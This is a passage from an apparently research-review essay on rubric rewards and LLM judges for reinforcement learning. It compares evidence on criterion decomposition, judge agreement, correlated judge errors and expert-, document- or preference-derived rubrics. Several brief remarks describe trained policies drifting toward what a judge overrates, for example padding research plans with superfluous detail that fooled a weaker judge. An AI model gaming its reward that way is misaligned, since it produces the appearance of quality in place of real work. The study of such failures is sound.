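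Rubric research has found something similar about weights. *Rethinking Rubric Generation* reports that GPT-4o, judging 350 pairs of responses with carefully refined rubrics, was 70.0% accurate when every criterion had the same weight. Accuracy was 72.4% with weights chosen by a language model and 73.3% with weights that corrected for correlated criteria. The gap between the best and worst schemes is about 12 pairs.

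The analogy with Meehl and Dawes is imperfect. They could check predictions against later outcomes, such as whether a student succeeded, but there is usually no such outcome to check a rubric reward against. Many of the inputs to their formulas were also measurements, like test scores and grades, that didn't depend on the expert's opinion, whereas one judge typically supplies all of a rubric's verdicts. So a formula can weigh the criteria consistently, but the judge's mistakes on individual criteria still affect the total.

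*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) compared holistic rubrics for LLM essay marking with analytic ones, which score each criterion separately. The analytic rubrics didn't consistently bring the LLMs' scores closer to people's. The researchers suggest that the outcome depends on how complicated the original holistic rubric was and on how the separate scores are combined.

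Their instruction-following test shows how much the combining rule can matter. Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of how closely two rankings agree, fell from 0.536 with the holistic rubric to 0.167 with the analytic one for a GPT judge, and from 0.470 to 0.166 for a Llama judge. The analytic rubric's combining rule ranked one response higher only if it was no worse than the other on any criterion, so a single mistaken verdict could block a correct preference. A weighted sum is less sensitive to single mistakes, but a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another.

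### Errors that decomposition leaves or adds

Two fairly specific benefits therefore carry over from human rating to LLM judges. Separate criteria can weaken a halo effect, and a fixed formula can make the weighing consistent. Neither corrects a judge that misinterprets a criterion or has a bias that affects every criterion in the same way. For example, if most criteria reward including something, a judge that gives credit too readily for a mention will over-credit long responses on many criteria at once.

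Breaking up a judgment can also add errors. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) asked judges whether a reference answer fully supported, partly supported or did not support another answer. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. The methods were compared using the same judge and inputs, with one call each. On the question-answering dataset ASQA, judges that split the answer into claims and checked each against the reference were 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than judges with a holistic rubric. Judges that instead split the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered each one were 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than those with the holistic rubric.

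Every claim in an incomplete answer may be true, so a judge that lists only those claims isn't prompted to look for omissions. With this method, GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers. Zhang made these answers by keeping half of the reference's short answers, which favors the method that checks coverage. On 60 examples that one author labeled by hand, splitting the answer did slightly better than the holistic rubric. Still, the study shows that a list of narrow questions helps only if it contains the right ones.

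A rubric writer can fail in the same way. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation*, rubrics that a model wrote from the prompt alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that any fixed, finite set of criteria completely fails to capture some true reward function. They use it to argue against scalar rewards, but the theorem as they state it applies to rubrics.

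*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric score can vary. The judge may reach different verdicts on the same criteria, or the writer may choose different requirements for a new rubric. During training, the policy's responses to a prompt are usually all scored with the same rubric. If that rubric omits the safe dose of bicarbonate, more judge calls will make the score more precise, but it still won't account for the dose.

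### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

Test designers distinguish reliability from validity. A reliable score stays about the same when the judge repeats the task or another judge takes over. A valid score tracks the quality it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. The variance formula and the finding in *Prosa* that three judges produced the same ranking are about reliability, not validity.

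*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found signs of this gap in a small test on dialogue ratings. More detailed instructions made the judges' scores less sensitive to prompt wording but, according to the paper, did not fundamentally improve the judges' ability to tell good responses from bad ones.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer criteria reduce both noise and bias. They used five LLM judges from three companies and three human-rated datasets covering news summaries, medical conversations and general dialogue. An editor model split the rubrics into 75 smaller criteria. They selected 23 on which the judges tended to disagree, and the editor rewrote these to remove ambiguity. As a control, the editor rewrote 23 of the other criteria in the same way. Nobody used the human ratings to choose or edit the criteria.

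On the news summaries, clarifying the contested criteria raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's $\alpha$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Editing the control criteria had almost no effect. But clarifying the contested criteria did not detectably change the judges' agreement with the expert ratings (the difference in Kendall's $\tau$ was −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

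Han and Kim explain that disagreement between judges can reveal that a criterion is ambiguous, but not which reading the human raters had in mind. An editor clarifying the criterion may settle on a reading that the raters didn't share. They recommend using disagreement to find the ambiguous criteria and a small set of human labels to decide how to resolve them.

In the same experiment, presenting the original rubric as a list of smaller criteria, while still asking for one score, slightly lowered agreement among the judges on the news summaries, from 0.577 to 0.556. The study is limited, however, because three of the five judges and the editor were Claude models, and the researchers didn't run a test that could show that human agreement stayed the same.

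Greater reliability would matter less if different judges made different mistakes, because combining their verdicts could then improve validity too. Direct evidence on this is scarce, but Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) provide some in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared LLM judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing an explanation. One of these was Jev, a commercial model. Three LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek received the same 5,003 response-criterion pairs, drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels.

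The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded ratings, 84 in all, and checked the three LLM judges' verdicts on them. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been independent. They also repeated 86.5% of the confident errors made by a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, compared with an expected 47.9%. On all seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

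Separating the criteria barely changed how often the LLM judges repeated Jev's confident errors. They repeated 96.8% of them when they read a whole rubric at once and 96.0% when they scored one criterion at a time. Taking the median verdict of several judges also did not do significantly better than using the most accurate single judge.

These percentages come from the errors where overlap was greatest. Across all of Jev's errors, the judges repeated its answer more often than they would have if their errors were independent, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the sets and 9 on the seventh. Some of the errors may be disputable. On the sets with several human raters, the raters themselves disagreed about 62 of the 72 cases. The judges may share a reasonable reading of a criterion that differs from the raters' unstated conventions. Even so, if the raters' reading is the intended one, another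 judge will often reward the same departure from it during training.

The skeptic can therefore accept that separate criteria can make a reward less noisy, and that a specific question about the bicarbonate dose may lead the judge to use medical knowledge it wouldn't use if asked for an overall score. Both effects could improve a trained policy. But if the judge is wrong about the dose, the rubric only gives a better estimate of its mistaken judgment, and correcting that judgment takes information the judge doesn't have.

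## The reply that rubrics bring in knowledge the judge lacks

Defenders also reply that the judge does not need knowledge of the correct answer if the rubric writer has it. If a physician's rubric specifies 150 mEq, even a judge with no knowledge of acidosis can check whether a response gives that figure, and the reward passes the physician's knowledge to the policy.

Suppose there are two candidate doses. The rubric writer names the right one with probability $q$, and the judge correctly reads whether a response recommends the named dose with probability $a$. The judge's verdict on the dose is then right with this probability:

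$$P(\text{right verdict}) = qa + (1-q)(1-a)$$

The judge's own medical knowledge doesn't appear in the formula. With $q=0.9$ and $a=0.95$, the verdict is right 86% of the time. If the rubric writer is guessing ($q=0.5$), it is right half the time, however carefully the judge reads. If the writer shares the policy's misconception ($q=0.1$), the verdict is right only 14% of the time, and a less careful judge ($a=0.8$) would be right more often, at 26%. So whether the reply holds depends on who writes the rubric and what information they have.

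Also, a reward can reinforce only what the policy already does some of the time. If none of its 16 responses to the bicarbonate prompt recommends 150 mEq, they all fail that item, and the physician's figure has no effect on the update.

### Criteria written by people

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, is the best-known collection of expert criteria. 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, and a judge applies them to a model's responses. But OpenAI built HealthBench to test models, and few developers can afford to have physicians write criteria for a whole training set.

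Some training work does use rubrics distilled from experts. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that a reward built only from retrieval signals gave the policy more to learn from but didn't improve task performance. Only the configuration that added a rubric distilled from subject-matter experts improved retrieval at both depths tested, and its gains held on three measures that don't depend on a judge. However, this result doesn't separate the effect of the expertise from that of the rubric format.

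*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) isolated the rubric writer's contribution more directly, by testing judges rather than training policies. It used 1,147 pairs of responses with human preference labels from existing benchmarks. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged two independent versions. Each judge then picked the better response with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human rubric. The researchers kept the model, prompts and decoding settings the same across all three conditions.

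| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, two of the judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing, because the researchers had favored pairs in which the worse response looks better. For example, it might be better formatted or at least 1.5 times as long. The gap of 22 to 28 points between human and self-written rubrics is therefore probably larger than it would be on ordinary prompts. Newer models may also write better criteria than these did.

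More inference compute did not close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed around 57%. Rounds of refinement didn't help much either. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria and 85.3% with eight.

The annotators and the models both wrote their rubrics from the instruction alone, without reference answers or other documents, so the annotators mostly added a sense of what matters. One user asked "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed 3%. The annotator supplied ground truth about what the user needed without using any specialist fact.

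An expert's criterion can correct the judge only if the judge acts on it. With human rubrics, the judge still used its own judgment. In one case, it noted that a response lacked the complete replacement code the rubric required, but chose that response anyway for its better explanation.

### Criteria drawn from documents

A cheaper way to bring in outside knowledge is to have a model generate the rubric from a trusted text. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-OSS-120B generated questions from scientific and technical documents, each with 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question, while the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also received the response, the rubric and the source passage.

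On held-out questions, the policy's average reward rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs from the same documents reached 41.8%. But the same judge supplied the training reward and scored this test, so the policy may partly have learned what that judge scores highly.

The outside benchmarks don't have this problem. Accuracy rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on GPQA Main, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and from 24.2% to 32.3% on its harder Diamond subset. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the untrained policy did no better than chance. Accuracy on two math benchmarks rose less, by 0.9 and 2.8 points. All these results come from a single training run.

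The experiment can't separate the effect of the rubric from that of the passage, because the judge always had both. It is also unclear how much of the documents' content the policy learned. The researchers expected "behavioral rather than factual" transfer, meaning habits such as precision and step-by-step justification.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) similarly used research papers to train a model to write research plans. For each paper, Llama-4-Maverick extracted a research goal, criteria that a good plan should meet, and a summary of the paper's own solution. Claude-4-Sonnet then selected the best examples and cut each rubric to ten items. The policy, Qwen-3-30B, received only the goal.

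The judge was a frozen copy of the initial policy, so it was no stronger than the model it trained. But it was given the rubric and the solution summary. It gave credit for a rubric item only if the relevant part of the plan also satisfied seven general guidelines, such as being specific and cost-efficient.

This study has unusually good evidence from people. Over 225 hours, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons (±5.3 points). When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the untrained model's for 2. The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan. The average plan's score rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 on a 10-point scale. The trained model did worse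 on feasibility and clarity, where experts preferred it 36.4% and 43.7% of the time.

Knowledge from a paper made the judge useful but didn't remove its weaknesses. The scores it gave kept rising during training, but after about step 120 they began to diverge from those of Claude-4-Sonnet, a stronger judge using the same rubrics. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have fooled the weaker judge. Training for longer would have helped less than the reward suggested, so Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100.

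Their ablations also complicate the claim that the useful signal came from the papers. Claude-4-Sonnet judged that a smaller policy satisfied 12.0% of rubric items before training and 29.7% after training with the full method. The policy still reached 20.9%, about half the improvement, without the paper-specific criteria, and 19.8% without the general guidelines. Claude-4-Sonnet scored plans on both, so removing either from training was bound to lower the score, but the general guidelines evidently mattered about as much as the criteria from the papers.

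The same pattern appears across subjects. A policy trained on medical papers showed a 15% relative improvement on machine-learning goals. Better planning habits could explain this gain, while facts from medical papers are unlikely to explain it.

### Criteria learned from preference labels

Human preferences are another outside source of knowledge. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed a model a prompt and two responses, told it which response was preferred, and asked for criteria that would explain the difference. The same model then judged the pair using its rubric, and the researchers kept the rubric only if the verdict matched the preference label. They used the remaining rubrics to train one model that writes rubrics from the prompt alone and another that applies them. *CDRRM* (2026) applies a similar filter.

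Their 8-billion-parameter system averaged 70.1% across a set of judging benchmarks. The untrained base model, writing and applying its own rubrics, averaged 57.7%, so training on the labels improved the results.

A label records which response is better but not why, and the filter can't recover the reason. Suppose the preferred response to the bicarbonate prompt gives the safe dose and is also more detailed. A criterion that rewards detail would reproduce the label just as well as one that states the dose. A rubric that led the judge to pick at random would pass the filter half the time.

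The labels don't always come from people, either. For the science and medical prompts in *OpenRubrics*, two reward models ranked the responses. In another part of the data, programs checked whether responses followed the instructions, so those labels don't depend on a language model's opinion the way the rankings do.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the rubric writer and the judge together. Their system, Rubric-ARM, rewards both models when the judge's verdict matches the preference label. Training alternates between the two models. The judge first learns to use rubrics from a fixed writer, and then the writer learns to produce rubrics that lead the fixed judge to the right verdict. They report an average gain of 4.7% on judging benchmarks.

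The Rubric-ARM writer is given only the prompt, so it can't tailor its criteria to incidental features of the preferred response. But its reward depends on whether the criteria lead this particular judge to the right verdict, not on whether they are true. In both systems, the outside information ends up in the models' parameters as a general pattern of what people prefer, as it does in an RLHF reward model. That pattern wouldn't supply the safe dose for a new patient unless the writer already had that information.

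### Retrieved evidence and program checks

Retrieval can supply facts about the specific question. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model for deep research, which involves searching the web and writing long answers with citations. A model writes the initial criteria for each question after reading search results about it. During training, it also compares the policy's responses and adds criteria that distinguish them, so information the policy finds can enter the rubric.

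The search results come from outside the models and can correct their factual errors. However, a model still selects the passages that matter, and the pages may be wrong. The later criteria are less independent of the policy than the initial ones, because they draw on what the policy found and wrote.

A judge can also gather evidence while scoring. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the judge may run up to three short programs per response.

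Program-checked criteria go further by replacing the judge's verdict with a program's. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* does this for questions about images. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as the time on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the known answer. The extractor sees neither the image nor the answer, so it can't fill in a value that the response doesn't contain. Criteria that need interpretation go to a judge, which has a written reference but not the image. About 61% of the criteria used to test the system were program-checked.

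The researchers tested these precautions on 1,000 deliberately faulty responses. They measured how often a criterion received credit it didn't deserve:

| Setup | No final answer | Adversarial response |
|---|---|---|
| Program check, answer hidden from extractor | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Program check removed | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| Answer shown to extractor | 15.7% | 22.4% |

Accuracy on normal responses was about 95% in all three setups. The differences are small, but a policy in training can repeat whichever errors increase its reward.

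Policies trained this way averaged 77.7% to 78.2% on 15 visual benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% for ordinary RLVR. The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint on those same benchmarks, so both sets of figures are somewhat optimistic. Among the channels discussed here, a program with a known answer comes closest to the independent check the skeptic asks for, but it covers only criteria that have such an answer, and models wrote the rubrics.

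### Training with a rubric but no judge

If the knowledge is in the rubric, a policy might be able to learn from it without a judge. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*. They first put the rubric in the model's prompt, which raised scores by 43 to 46 percentage points on medical prompts and 31 to 35 on science prompts. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 33% to 78% on the medical set. Part of this gain is unsurprising, since the model could read the criteria that would determine its score.

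They then used self-distillation, with no judge scoring responses, to train the model to do better without the rubric. The student writes a response from the prompt alone, and training moves its next-token probabilities toward those of the teacher, a frozen copy of the model that has the rubric in its prompt.

Across four models, this raised scores by an average of 6.1 points on medical benchmarks and 4.9 on science. GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised them by 5.9 and 4.5 points, and its medical training alone needed about a million judge calls. Most results come from single runs, and Rezaei and colleagues treat the two methods as roughly equal.

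Much of the useful signal therefore appears to lie in the rubric's text. Training can extract it through the judge's verdicts or through the policy's own reaction to the text. The judge can still matter. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, GRPO scored 39.2% on the science test and self-distillation scored 35.9%, although the two were level on the medical test.

The rubrics in this study were generated automatically, so the signal isn't necessarily ground truth, and some of it may be distilled from the models that wrote them. On new prompts, the trained models kept only about 20% of the medical improvement that came from reading the rubric, and 11% of the science improvement. Much of a rubric's value is probably specific to its prompt, which would fit the evidence from the document studies that policies mainly learn general habits.

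### Credit for the expert or the rubric

The skeptic can accept most of these results but attribute them to the knowledge supplied by the physician, the paper or the people who labeled the data. A developer could give the same material to a judge that returns one score. Neither *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* nor the co-scientist study reports training against such a judge, so neither shows that the knowledge had to be written as a list of criteria.

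*RubricBench* offers some support for this answer. It tested three published procedures for applying the human rubrics with Gemini-3-Flash, and accuracy ranged from 80.6% to 85.3%. That range is much smaller than the 27-point gap between human and self-written criteria, so accuracy depended far more on the content of the criteria than on how the judge applied them.

The format may still have practical advantages. A strong model can read a long document once and turn it into a short list that a cheaper judge uses thousands of times. A checklist can also cover everything a good response needs, while a reference answer is only one example. In the self-distillation experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 36.8% on the medical test when its frozen copy read the rubric, and 34.0% when the copy read a sample answer written using the rubric. This is weak evidence against reference answers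 in general, because the same small model wrote the sample.

Showing the judge a trusted answer also has a drawback, as we saw with the faulty image responses. The problem affects rubric judges as well as Likert judges, because a criterion that states the figure of 150 mEq also reveals the answer. Only a setup that hides the target avoids this.

A judge that reads a physician's criteria and returns one score is already using a rubric method, implicit aggregation, so the disagreement with the skeptic is about whether to score the items separately. Giving the judge documents or a reference answer is a real alternative to a rubric, and Gunjal and colleagues' training runs include a Likert judge that sees a reference answer.

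The skeptic's claim that rubrics add no new ground truth is strongest when a model writes a rubric from the prompt alone and then applies it, although a rubric writer trained on human preferences is a partial exception. The self-written rubrics in *RubricBench* are close to this case, and they raised accuracy by only 1.6 to 6.5 points for six of the seven judges. The seventh, DeepSeek-v3.2, gained 19 points, so writing out criteria can sometimes help a judge use what it already knows.

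## Whether judges agree with people more often when given a rubric

Researchers can test a judge without training a policy. They give it pairs of responses to the same prompt, already knowing which response in each pair is better, and count how often the judge prefers that one. This share is the judge's pairwise accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers may know which response is better because people compared the two, they have an answer key, or they deliberately made a good response worse. Only the pairs that people compared show whether the judge agrees with people.

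The measure suits rubric rewards fairly well, since GRPO also trains a model by comparing responses to the same prompt. But if a judge scores the responses separately and gives both a 7, the tie counts as an error or, in some studies, as half an error. A judge that often gives ties can therefore score below 50% without rating worse responses higher.

### Approved medical answers and altered copies

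Gunjal and colleagues built their test from HealthBench prompts that had a clinician-approved answer. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the approved answer to be "strictly worse" but still plausible. After screening the rewrites by hand, they had 3,027 pairs of approved and worsened answers. Judge models of various sizes scored each answer from 1 to 10, with or without a rubric, and a judge was correct on a pair if it scored the approved answer higher. The rubric judges used implicit aggregation, so the test measures the effect of reading a rubric, not of scoring its items separately.

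A rubric raised accuracy for every judge. Small judges gained the most, which brought them closer to the large ones. Rubrics written with a reference answer helped more than rubrics written without one, but both were better than no rubric. These results fit the reply that rubrics bring in knowledge. A small judge presumably knows less medicine, so it has more to gain from a rubric that a stronger model wrote after reading a reference answer.

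However, the altered answers probably give judges with a rubric an advantage. The instructions to o3 suggested removing dosages, safety warnings and step-by-step instructions, or replacing specific advice with generalities. Medical rubrics typically list such details. If o3 had cut "150 mEq" from the bicarbonate answer, a judge with the seven-item rubric would only have to look for that figure, while a judge without a rubric would have to notice that something was missing from an answer that still read well.

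The reference answers may add to this advantage. For a HealthBench prompt, the obvious reference is the approved answer, which is also one of the two responses being judged. If the researchers used it, each rubric summarized that response, and the judge only had to pick the response that matched the rubric. Rubrics written without a reference avoid this problem, so their smaller gain is better evidence that rubrics help in general.

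Ties could also explain part of the improvement. Suppose a Likert judge ties on 20% of pairs and judges 80% of the others correctly. Its accuracy is 64%. If a rubric halved the number of ties and changed nothing else, accuracy would rise to 72%.

A checklist of required content is less useful for detecting some of the changes the instructions allowed o3 to make, such as disorganizing the answer, making its tone dismissive or adding outdated medical information. A fairer test would use pairs of responses that models wrote independently, because a judge compares such pairs during training.

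### Checklists that help some judges

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2025) found less consistent benefits. GPT-4o wrote checklists from the prompt alone, using six methods that varied the number and detail of the items. Eight judges then used the checklists on two datasets with human labels. LLMBar tests whether a judge can tell which of two responses follows the instructions better. In InFoBench, experts rated 250 responses from 1 to 5. Judges given a checklist answered each item with yes, no or "not applicable", then gave their own overall verdict.

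Each judge evaluated every case ten times, so the researchers could also test giving a judge a checklist only when its ten verdicts without one were inconsistent.

Checklists helped mainly in pairwise comparison. On LLMBar, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. The selective policy significantly improved results in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. These included all six methods for GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B, five for Qwen2.5-7B and three for Qwen2.5-32B, but none for the other four judges. On InFoBench, the selective policy brought no significant improvement for any judge, and every judge did worst with one of the checklist methods.

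No method was best in every case. Telling the checklist writer to consider possible answers gave GPT-4o its best results on both datasets, but gave Gemma-2-9B its worst result on InFoBench. For a question about the derivative of $2x^2+5x$, the basic method produced items such as whether the response correctly applied the power rule. Considering possible answers led to an item on whether the response had reached $4x+5$, which a judge can check without doing calculus.

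Small judges gained only slightly on LLMBar, but they gained the most in Gunjal and colleagues' test. The tasks may explain the difference. An instruction usually states its own requirements, so a checklist based on it gives a small judge little new information, while a medical rubric can supply facts missing from the prompt, such as a dose.

Furuhashi and colleagues also studied the checklists that moved Qwen2.5-7B's scores away from the human ratings. They removed one item at a time and found that about 40% of the items lowered agreement, usually by a small amount. Yet they judged more than 85% of the most harmful items to be reasonable, and most of those overlapped with criteria that people had written, so reading a checklist isn't enough to tell whether it will help. They suspect that the human ratings are partly responsible. The experts who rated InFoBench didn't agree closely with one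 another, with correlations of 0.353 on the easier prompts and 0.519 on the harder ones. The judge may also have applied reasonable items badly or given minor ones too much weight.

### Rubrics that are worse than none

A rubric can also lower accuracy by much more. GPT-4o lost about 13 points on JudgeBench when it used rubrics it had written from the prompt alone. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, math and coding, and pairs one correct response with one incorrect response. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* repeats the comparison with Llama 3.1 405B and with PPE, a set of about 10,200 human preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. In each case, the same model wrote the rubrics and judged the responses.

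| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Split and filtered, adjusted weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

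Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points in all four columns. The paper attributes this to generic criteria adding noise or distracting the judge. But noise alone would pull accuracy toward 50%, not below it to 42.9% or 41.5%.

Ties are one possible explanation. The method gives each response a yes or no on every criterion and counts the yeses. Two responses that both satisfy "shows the calculation" and "explains each step" get the same score, even if only one has the right answer. If 30% of the pairs tied and counted as errors, a judge that was right on 61% of the rest would have an accuracy of 43%. Ties might also explain why self-written rubrics did no such harm in *RubricBench*, where the judge still picked the better response itself.

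The paper's remedy is Recursive Rubric Decomposition. It builds a rubric in four steps.

1. The rubric writer reads the prompt and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the samples satisfy a criterion, the writer splits it into narrower ones. For example, "recommends bicarbonate" might become "recommends only a partial correction at first" and "recommends about 150 mEq over four hours".
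3. One filter discards criteria that favor the responses of a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those of GPT-4o. Another uses a language model to remove criteria that overlap with existing ones.
4. The process stops once the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The method then adjusts the weights so that similar criteria don't dominate the total. It estimates $\Sigma$, the variances and covariances of the criterion scores, from unlabeled responses and sets the weights as follows:

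$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with equal variance, two of which have a correlation of 0.8 while the third is independent of both. The two correlated criteria make up 67% of the total weight with equal weights and 60% with this formula.

Splitting accounted for little of GPT-4o's recovery on JudgeBench. Showing the rubric writer the sample responses had already raised accuracy from 42.9% to 66.8%. Splitting and filtering together added 3.2 points, and adjusting the weights added another 3.3. The 3.2 points may overstate the gain, because the researchers tried four rejection limits on this benchmark and this result uses the best one, 15. With equal weights, the other three limits gave 66.3% to 68.6%, about the same as without splitting.

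The evidence for splitting and filtering rubrics is stronger on PPE, which is much larger and where they added 6.5 points for GPT-4o. In three of the four columns, rubrics written after seeing sample responses were still slightly worse than no rubric, and only the split and filtered versions did better than no rubric. However, seeing the samples produced the largest single improvement in every column.

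The results also depend on which model wrote the samples. When GPT-4o wrote all of them, the full method reached only 62.3% on JudgeBench. With equal weights it reached 57.4%, less than two points above GPT-4o's accuracy without a rubric. So about 11 points of the full method's 17.7-point gain over no rubric depended on Gemini's responses. The paper suggests that the writer benefits from seeing diverse styles of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more of these questions correctly, so its responses showed the writer the right answers. If so, much of the gain is distillation from another model, which the skeptic already accepts can work.

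The first filter relies on the similar assumption that the stronger model's responses are better. The paper warns that this assumption can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, and recommends turning off or replacing the filter in those cases.

The benefit of the adjusted weights may not carry over to other rubrics. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and each judge's verdicts fixed and changed only how they combined the verdicts. With simple importance weights, accuracy was 73.2% for one judge and 73.0% for another. Adjusting for correlation in the same way as *Rethinking Rubric Generation* lowered the first figure to 72.2% and raised the second to 73.3%.

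### Checking for the right things

In these experiments, changing a rubric's content usually affected accuracy more than changing how finely it was divided or how its items were weighted. *RubricBench* found the same when it replaced self-written criteria with human-written ones.

A rubric's content is hard to improve through instructions alone. Qian and colleagues told a rubric writer to produce criteria that were valid, separated good responses from bad ones and led different judges to the same verdict. On 750 pairs from *RubricBench*, average accuracy rose only from 48.1% to 48.4%. It reached 49.9% when they discarded invalid revised criteria and chose among the rest by testing them on sample responses.

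They also measured how many of the experts' criteria a model could produce on its own. A plain list covered 52% according to one judge and 42% according to another. Building the list by repeatedly dividing broad topics into narrower ones raised coverage to 57% and 44%, which still left out more than 40% of the criteria by either judge's count. Part of the gain measured by the first judge came from extra attempts, since plain lists averaged 57% when the model made as many calls as this method used.

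Chen and colleagues cite Zhang's study as evidence that a holistic judge with a detailed rubric does better where completeness matters. On ASQA, that judge did better than judges that split the candidate answer into claims, but not better than judges that split the reference answer. A list of the reference answer's claims is in effect a rubric, so this result also suggests that a rubric's content matters.

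On QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have several correct answers, judges using the holistic rubric were also more accurate than judges that split the candidate's answer. The difference was 1.75 to 7 points, and the holistic judges used fewer tokens. On a sample of 50 ASQA items, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 78% accurate when it split the answer, whether or not the prompt explicitly told it to consider completeness, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the holistic prompt.

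The order reversed on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are typically common misconceptions. Judges that split the candidate's answer into claims were 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate than holistic judges, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the four. A claim-by-claim check can find a false claim because, unlike an omission, the claim appears in the answer.

Zhang's judges did everything in a single call, so the study doesn't test a rubric judge that scores each criterion in isolation. Qian and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They edited good responses to violate particular expert criteria, then asked judges which criteria each response failed. When judging each criterion independently, one judge identified exactly the right set for 26.8% of the responses with a single violation, and another for 33.9%. This standard is demanding, since a judge that was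 right about each criterion 88% of the time would get all of ten criteria right only 28% of the time. Accuracy rose to 30.8% and 37.3% when the judges also saw the broader headings each criterion belonged to, and it also rose in the tests with several violations. A criterion may therefore lose some of its meaning when a judge sees it alone.

A rubric based on a single reference answer could penalize good responses for leaving out parts of the reference. Zhang had two Claude models answer 50 ASQA questions in their own words. Judges that split the reference into parts accepted only 16% to 38% of these full answers as complete. Some of the answers probably were incomplete, but others may have been good despite leaving something out. Gunjal and colleagues' test couldn't reveal this problem, because the better response in every pair was the reference answer itself.

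## Training runs that compare rubric rewards with a single overall score

Training the same model once with a rubric reward and once with a single overall score tests rubrics more directly than measuring how accurately a judge ranks a fixed set of responses. During training, the policy keeps changing and moves toward whatever the judge overrates, so a judge that ranks more accurately doesn't necessarily train a better policy. The comparison isolates the effect of the rubric only if little else differs. The rubric run may also have had a better-informed judge or more judge calls, and the final test may itself be a rubric.

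### Rubrics and reference answers

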